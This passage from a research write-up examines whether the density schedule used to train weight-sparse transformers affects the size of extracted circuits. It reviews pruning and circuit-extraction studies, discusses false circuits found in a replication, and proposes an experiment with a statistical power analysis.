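If this is right, a linear ramp should be especially bad for circuit compactness. When the ramp to 0.1% density takes the first half of training, the model stays above 10% density for 45% of the run with a linear schedule, 27% with a cubic one and 17% with an exponential one. The linear schedule therefore gives the model the most time to learn spread-out concepts and the least time to concentrate them. The prediction is unclear for a ramp of only a few steps, because density falls very steeply but the model has hardly learned anything that could be spread out.

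Gao and colleagues measured finished models and found that lower density makes the residual stream's activations more concentrated, with a few large values and many near zero. Some concepts remain spread across several nodes even in their sparse models, though much less than in dense ones. They suggest that a small amount of overlap may be useful to the model, or that much wider models would remove it. Neither explanation involves the schedule, and no one seems to have tracked how concentrated the concepts are during a ramp. Yan and colleagues point out that a weights-only version of their method could follow circuits step by step through training, but they leave this to future work.

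The second argument is that selecting weights by size favours whatever the model learned early. A connection that has been useful since the start has had thousands of steps to grow, while one that becomes useful late in the ramp starts from zero and has to pass the threshold in a single step. The model might therefore build new abilities out of old connections, which could take more edges than a direct route. This is plausible given how the projection works, but it is conjecture. Reuse could also make circuits smaller, because reusing a connection avoids adding another.

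Dead neurons are a third way the schedule could affect compactness. Once a neuron loses its last outgoing weight, its incoming weights get no gradient, and weight decay shrinks them until the projection removes them too. The neuron can recover only if an outgoing weight returns first. In a 20,000-step run, a linear ramp over the first half takes 90 steps to go from 1% to 0.1% density, while an exponential one takes about 3,300. Over that range, a typical neuron goes from about 20 incoming and 20 outgoing weights to about two of each, so a slower descent gives it more chance to adjust.

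Gao and colleagues find many dead neurons in their models, even with their rule that protects a few weights per neuron. They don't report when the neurons die or whether the number depends on the schedule. If a steep ramp kills more neurons, it probably enlarges the circuits, because widening a model at fixed L0 makes its circuits smaller and losing neurons makes the model effectively narrower.

### What pruning does to the features of a trained model

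Compression research gives some indication of how much a model's representations depend on which weights are removed. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed up to 60% of the weights from three trained language models with one to two billion parameters, in one step and without retraining.

The comparison of the models before and after pruning used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. One autoencoder was trained on the dense model and one on the pruned model. A feature counted as surviving if it and a feature in the other dictionary were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table compares magnitude pruning with Wanda, which scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input.

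| Model | Density | Features surviving magnitude pruning | Features surviving Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 80% | 73.2% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 70% | 52.1% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 40% | 1.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 70% | 21.3% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 51.1% | 71.1% |

At the same density, the choice of which weights to keep made a large difference. This supports part of the case for schedules, since a schedule affects which weights survive. But these models weren't retrained after pruning. Magnitude pruning to 70% density raised Gemma 3's perplexity from 64 to 333, so many features may have disappeared simply because the model no longer worked well. Borobia and colleagues note that retraining could let the model reorganize its features, and so could a hold phase.

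They also found that rarely active features survived more often than common ones. In Gemma 3 at 70% density, 76.0% of the rarest fifth survived magnitude pruning, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth. They suggest that common features are easier to damage because they share more weights with one another. If the same held during a density ramp, circuits for frequent patterns might change more than circuits for unusual ones.

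The autoencoders' initialization may be a simpler explanation for at least part of this. Two autoencoders trained on the same model with different random seeds shared fewer than 4% of their features, so the dictionaries depend heavily on their starting values. Borobia and colleagues used seed 0 as the reference when they compared dense and pruned models. If the autoencoders for both models started from the same random values, some features could match because training had hardly moved them. Rarely active features get the fewest updates, so they would match best even if pruning treated all features alike.

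Removing a surviving feature also changed the model's predictions about as much as removing a lost one, with a difference of at most 1.2%. This test may not have been sensitive enough to find a difference. The autoencoder for the dense Gemma 3 left 37% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and if the comparison was with the unmodified model, that error would have added a similar amount to every measurement.

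*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) applies autoencoders trained on dense models to pruned versions of those models and finds that the middle layers are the most sensitive to pruning, across all the pruning methods and sparsity levels it tests. A schedule that gives every layer the same density may therefore affect features in some layers more than in others. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning an image transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation, which is another reason not to infer simple circuits from sparse weights.

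None of this work tests a schedule. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* comes closer in method, because it trains its models with sparse weights and uses three random seeds at each density. But its main experiment varies the final density, not the schedule for reaching it.

### Why the schedule might not matter

If the mask can still change after the ramp, early choices need not be permanent. Gao and colleagues' method keeps the gradients dense by design, so training keeps pushing useful missing connections to return. How many weights return during the hold phase is unknown.

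A long hold phase could also erase the effects of early training on the sizes of the weights. AdamW shrinks each weight slightly at every step, so a weight that gets no gradient during the hold phase ends at

$$w_{\text{end}} \approx w_{\text{start}}\; e^{-\lambda \sum_t \eta_t}$$

With the weight decay of 0.1 that Gao and colleagues use and a hold phase of 10,000 steps, the result depends strongly on the average learning rate:

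| Average learning rate in the hold phase | Share of the weight's size that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% |

At the higher rates, a connection that grew large early in training survives only if it remains useful. The learning rates in their plots are around 0.1, but it is unclear whether they are from before or after the L0 factor is applied, so the actual shrinkage is uncertain.

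But erasing the old sizes wouldn't necessarily erase the old arrangement. If a concept passes through eight connections, each is useful as long as the others are there, and gradients will maintain all eight. Moving the concept into one neuron might require a temporary increase in loss, which training tends to avoid. Gao and colleagues believe that their method doesn't explore different masks as efficiently as it could. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it makes it less likely that every schedule ends with equally good connections.

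In compression research, Srinivas and colleagues found that removed weights almost never returned during an ordinary cubic ramp, which is another reason to doubt that training corrects mistakes in the mask. Their networks trained at small learning rates and without the sharkfin, so the masks in weight-sparse transformers may change more easily.

Even if mistakes in the mask are never corrected, the choice of schedule might not change circuit size. Two schedules could preserve different neurons that perform the same function with the same number of edges.

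The schedule seems more likely to have a moderate effect on circuit size than no effect. The bug suggests that a steep cut to a small part of the model does little harm when half of training remains, and short ramps can reach a similar loss. Neither result rules out a difference in circuit size when the schedule changes for the whole model. An effect is most likely in the largest, sparsest models, for which Gao and colleagues extend the ramp to 80% of training. With linear learning-rate decay, the total learning rate over the hold phase is then only 16% of the total after a ramp that ends at 50%, which leaves much less opportunity to replace connections selected early in training.

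## How could one tell whether two schedules gave different circuits?

One could train two models that differ only in their density schedule, extract a circuit for each task from both, and compare the circuits' sizes. A difference in size could still come from the extraction instead of the schedule, because extraction is itself an optimization and can find small circuits that work differently from the model they come from. A convincing comparison therefore also needs controls that catch these false circuits, and some measures that don't depend on a single extraction run.

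### How the extraction works

Gao and colleagues put an on-off switch on every node of the trained model and leave the weights alone. Each switch has a trainable number $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1, which determines what the node passes on:

$$x_i \;\mapsto\; \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } \tau_i > 0 \\ \bar x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x_i$ is the node's activation and $\bar x_i$ is its average over the pretraining text. Replacing an activation with its average, called mean ablation, removes the node's information about a particular prompt but keeps its usual level. Each switch has one setting for all prompts and token positions.

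Training the switches minimizes the task loss plus a penalty on the number $k$ of nodes left on:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + c\,k$$

A step function has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth curve of similar shape. After training, Gao and colleagues look for the value of $k$ that gives a task loss of exactly 0.15, which means a typical probability of 86% for the correct token. This $k$ sometimes differs a lot from the number of nodes left on at the end of training.

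They also rescale and shift the circuit's output scores before measuring the loss, and say it's unclear whether this is justified in general. This step can determine whether a circuit meets the target loss. If a circuit always prefers the right token, but only by 0.2 in the scores, its loss over the two candidate tokens is 0.60, far above the target. Multiplying the scores by 10 lowers the loss to 0.13, which meets the target.

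The separate tuning for each model and task uses an automatic search called CARBS, which sets the penalty $c$, the learning rate and the other extraction settings. With $E_j$ edges in the circuit for task $j$, the geometric mean that Gao and colleagues report is

$$S = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{20} E_j\right)^{1/20}$$

The tasks include choosing between read and write mode from a file's name, and telling whether a variable holds a set or a string. The geometric mean keeps a few large circuits from dominating, but it also hides effects on single tasks. Halving the circuit for one task lowers $S$ by only 3.4%, so schedules should also be compared on each task separately. The penalty applies to nodes, while the reported size is in edges, and the circuit with the fewest nodes may not have the fewest edges.

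Gao and colleagues checked that their circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. Ablating only the circuit's nodes ruins performance on the task. They acknowledge that mean ablation is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values it takes on other text, and that their circuits don't fully pass the stricter test. But they argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help.

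### False circuits in Drori's replication

Drori's replication gives reasons to doubt that argument. Drori reproduced the smaller circuits on most tasks, but also tested whether the circuits work the way the model does and found several that don't.

One test compared circuits extracted for a real task and a nonsense task. In the real task, the model reads the start of a sentence about a named person and has to continue with "he" or "she". In the nonsense task, the correct continuation is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model never learned this rule, yet the extraction found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar loss on the real task. A small circuit with low loss therefore doesn't prove that the model contains the mechanism.

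Other circuits solved a real task, but not the way the full model does. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last token to the name. The extracted pronoun circuit has no nodes to direct that head's attention, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the value nodes it kept are active almost only on names.

A node's role can also change when the other nodes are removed. One node separates questions from statements in the extracted circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question.

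The test most relevant to schedules repeated the extraction 100 times on one model, with different random starts and data orders. Each prompt named two people, and the correct pronoun referred to the first. In the prompts used for extraction, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by tracking the first person's gender or by picking the opposite of the second person's. Only the first strategy works when both people have the same gender.

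The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender ones, so it must mostly track the first person mentioned. Of the 100 extractions, 77 reached a loss below 0.15, and many of these gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. So the same model and settings produced circuits that behaved in opposite ways on new inputs. All 100 runs used one set of tuned settings, and Drori cautions that an unlucky set could have affected all of them.

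Drori used zero ablation, which sets removed activations to zero, because it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation. The false circuits are therefore not direct evidence against Gao and colleagues' own circuits. Drori now thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name.

Drori concludes that the extraction method is flawed, and that these results are weak evidence about whether training with sparse weights is promising. A sparse model may well have simple mechanisms that a better method would find.

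### How extraction can create or hide a difference

The same flaw could bias a comparison of schedules in either direction. Suppose a steep ramp leaves a concept spread over 20 nodes, each contributing 0.05 to the correct answer, while a gentle ramp gathers it into one node that contributes 1. The first model should have the larger circuit. But transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer, so removing most nodes can amplify those that remain. If the amplification is tenfold, two of the 20 nodes contribute as much as all 20 did in the full model. The extraction then finds two nodes in the first model and one in the second, which hides most of the difference in circuit size.

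Drori saw signs of this amplification. Holding the rescaling at the full model's values made the circuits much larger at a given loss. It improved the circuits' behaviour on new prompts in a wide model but worsened it in a narrower one, so this correction alone doesn't make circuits reliable.

The study *Sparse but Not Simpler* measured how much such choices change a comparison between two models. It extracted circuits for single image classes from a dense image transformer and from versions with 70% or 90% of the weights removed. In one test, the extraction processed all the images of the class before any others. As a share of all nodes, the 90%-sparse model's circuits were then 6.1 percentage points larger than the dense model's. When the images were shuffled, the gap was 1.46 points.

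Amplification could change the sign of the difference in circuit size. With amplification limited, the circuits of the 70%- and 90%-sparse models were 0.77 and 0.29 points larger than the dense model's. Without the limit, they were 0.18 and 2.32 points smaller. Only the 0.77-point difference was clearly distinguishable from zero, so it is safest not to trust a small gap found with only one extraction method.

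That study also found false circuits with mean ablation, so the problem isn't limited to zero ablation. When the extraction aimed to match the labels instead of the model's own decisions, it could find circuits that identified an unrelated class as the target class with 92.9% accuracy on new images. Random relabelings stayed near chance, at 52.5%. The false circuits were far from tiny, though, using 19% of the model's nodes.

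Comparing which nodes the circuits contain is harder still. Two extractions from the same model gave circuits of similar size, but only 65% of the nodes found in at least one circuit were in both. For circuits of equal size, about 79% of each circuit's nodes would also be in the other. If circuits from two schedules differed by this much, they would differ no more than two extractions from one model.

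### Explaining single weights

The short rules that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim obtain for single weights don't depend on choosing a task or a circuit. Each rule has to pass two tests. First they restore the weight only where the rule applies and measure the share of the lost performance that returns, which they call recovery. Then they restore it only where the rule does not apply, and call that share the inverse. The score is

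$$\min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse})$$

For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies cuts the increase to 0.0001, recovery is 90%. If restoring it everywhere else cuts the increase only to 0.0009, the inverse is 10%, and the score is 0.9. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and its rule covers at most half of the text.

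The share that passes depends heavily on how strict the test is. The table compares the results on one new piece of text with the rates given earlier from a stricter test, which used ten pieces and allowed for variation between them.

| Model | One new text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
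| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract reports that 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description, a range that matches neither column. The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, consistent with the single-text results. The stricter figures are better for comparing schedules because they exclude weights that passed by chance.

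With the current samples, two schedules would have to differ by nearly 5 points for a clear result, because the 15.0% rate has a standard error of 1.7 points. Testing four times as many weights would halve the difference needed. The same language model should write the rules for every schedule, since changing the language model moved the rates by up to 30 points, although the four models still ranked in the same order.

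The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, and they mostly cover only one token or its immediate neighbours. For one weight in the quotation-mark circuit, the best rule based on the current token alone scored −0.98, while one that also used up to eight previous tokens scored 0.83.

Redundancy is a bigger problem for comparing schedules. If a ramp leaves a concept on eight parallel connections where one would do, the same rule could explain all eight. The share of explained weights would then be high even though the circuit was eight times larger than necessary. Counting distinct rules as well as explained weights would help to reveal this.

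A similar method works on whole neurons. A language model describes what activates a neuron, then uses the description to sort new examples into active and inactive ones. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small story model in which only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at a time. The sorting was correct 86.6% of the time for this model, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss. The model's activations are sparse but its weights are dense, so these results are not evidence about density schedules, but the test would also work on weight-sparse models.

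### Comparing masks after matching neurons

One could also compare the weight masks directly, but two identical models can have completely different masks. Neurons have no natural order. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders the neurons of an MLP layer and $\sigma$ is the activation function, then

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x) = (W_2 P^\top)\,\sigma(P W_1 x)$$

Two models can compute the same output but have their nonzero weights in different places, because their neurons are in a different order. We therefore have to match the neurons of the two models before comparing masks. One way is to run both models on the same text and pair neurons to maximize the total correlation of their activations. Residual channels need a single matching for the whole model, because every layer reads from and writes to the same channels. The channels within each attention head have to stay together.

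After matching, the overlap of masks $M_A$ and $M_B$ is the number of connections they share divided by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|M_A \cap M_B|}{|M_A \cup M_B|}$$

At 0.1% density, two random masks for a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix share about four of their 4,194 connections, so even a modest overlap would be far above chance. But errors in matching nodes between the two networks quickly reduce the measured overlap. If the matching pairs 80% of the nodes correctly at each end, only about 64% of the shared connections can line up.

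The baseline for this overlap is the overlap between two models trained with the same schedule but different random seeds. If models with different schedules overlap just as much, changing the schedule hasn't altered the connections more than changing the seed does. A lower overlap would show that the schedules keep different connections, but not which set is easier to understand.

### Predicting mistakes on new inputs

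A good account of a circuit should predict when the full model fails. Gao and colleagues tested this with the list-nesting circuit, which averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. The numbers below are invented, including the threshold of 0.07 for treating a list as nested.

| Input | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | Flat |
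| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Nested |
| Long nested list | 2 | 80 | 0.025 | Flat (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 30 | 0.10 | Nested (wrong) |

The full model made both kinds of mistake. This is stronger evidence for the circuit than a low loss on ordinary prompts, because the predictions were about inputs that weren't used to find it. Drori's same-gender prompts provide the same kind of test, and many extracted circuits failed it.

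Such inputs may not distinguish schedules well. Gao and colleagues found that long lists also cause errors in dense models of similar ability, so two sparse models could easily both fail on them. A finer test would measure how quickly each model's error rate grows with list length. If the curves differ, the models probably count brackets differently, but models with matching curves could still have circuits of different sizes.

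### An experiment

The best setting for a direct test is Gao and colleagues' standard model, with a width of 2,048 and a target density of 0.1%. One would have to fix the bug in the embedding schedule, so that the whole model follows the planned curve, and remove the rule that protects four weights per neuron, since it could keep the density above the target.

The full grid would cross these choices:

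- **Shape:** linear, cubic or exponential.
- **Ramp length:** 0.5%, 50% or 80% of training.
- **Starting density:** 100% or 10%.

That makes 18 schedules. Training at 0.1% density from the first step and using a linear ramp over 25% of training bring the total to 20. The linear ramp has the same average density as a cubic ramp over 50%, so comparing the two separates the effect of shape from the effect of time at low density.

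Each schedule needs its own learning-rate sweep, with the factor that raises the rate as density falls. The sweep should use different random seeds from the main runs and select the rate by pretraining loss. Selecting it by circuit size would favour any schedule whose extracted circuit was small by chance.

Extracting circuits takes too much compute to do for the whole grid, so one could extract them for only six schedules. Five start dense and reduce density linearly over 0.5%, 25% or 50% of training, or along a cubic or exponential curve over 50%. The sixth has no dense start and no ramp. All six end at the same density, but their pretraining losses may differ. To compare circuit sizes at the same loss, one could train each schedule with three token budgets, stretching the ramp in proportion, and plot circuit size against loss. This requires the schedules' loss ranges to overlap. One should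 also report the results at equal token budgets, because a schedule that needs more tokens to reach the same loss has a real disadvantage.

Repeating the training matters more than repeating the extraction. With $n$ training seeds and $m$ extractions from each model, the variance of a schedule's average log circuit size is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{nm}$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the variation between trained models and $\sigma_E$ the variation between extractions. Extra extractions shrink only the second term. The next table assumes that both are 0.2, or roughly 20%, which is a guess. It shows how much larger one schedule's circuits would have to be for a 95% interval to exclude no difference.

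| Training seeds | Extractions per model | Size difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 64% |
| 5 | 5 | 38% |
| 5 | 20 | 35% |
| 10 | 5 | 23% |

So five training seeds would be enough to detect a large effect but not a subtle one. Six schedules, five seeds and three token budgets give 90 models. With one search for each model and four more for each of the 30 at the middle budget, 20 tasks would need about 1.1 million pruning runs. Using eight tasks would cut this to 430,000.

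The extraction should aim to reproduce each model's own choices, limit how much it amplifies the nodes it keeps, and test replacing the removed nodes' values both with their means and with values from other text. It should also be run on a nonsense task for every model. If one schedule gives smaller circuits for both real and nonsense tasks, its model may simply be easier for the extraction to exploit.

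Another useful test is to remove each circuit and measure how much of the ability remains. In one example from Korznikov and colleagues, a circuit of 11 neurons reproduced 95% of the model's probability for the next word, but the model kept 20% of that probability without those neurons, so other neurons provided a partial backup. If a schedule gives small circuits with many backups, the model is less simple than the circuit size suggests.

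The possible results would support different views:

| Result at equal density and loss | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Cubic over 50% gives smaller circuits than linear over both 25% and 50% | The shape of the ramp matters |
| Cubic over 50% and linear over 25% tie, and both beat linear over 50% | Time at low density matters more than shape |
| The 0.5% ramp matches the 50% linear ramp, but no ramp gives larger circuits | A brief dense start is enough |
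| The 0.5% ramp and no ramp both give larger circuits than the 50% linear ramp | A long ramp helps to form compact circuits |
| All six have similar sizes, with intervals narrow enough to exclude a large gap | The schedule has little effect on circuit size |
| A gap appears with only one type of ablation, and the explained weights don't differ | The extraction produced the gap |
| Sizes match, but masks overlap less between schedules than between seeds | The schedules give different circuits of similar size |

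A useful first step would be to repeat the full search several times on a few existing sparse models, which would measure $\sigma_E$ without any new training. Gao and colleagues have released the weights and circuits of all the sparse models in their experiments, and Drori has published code for the extraction. If circuit sizes from the same model often differ by 50%, the extraction needs to be made more consistent before anyone trains 90 models to compare schedules.
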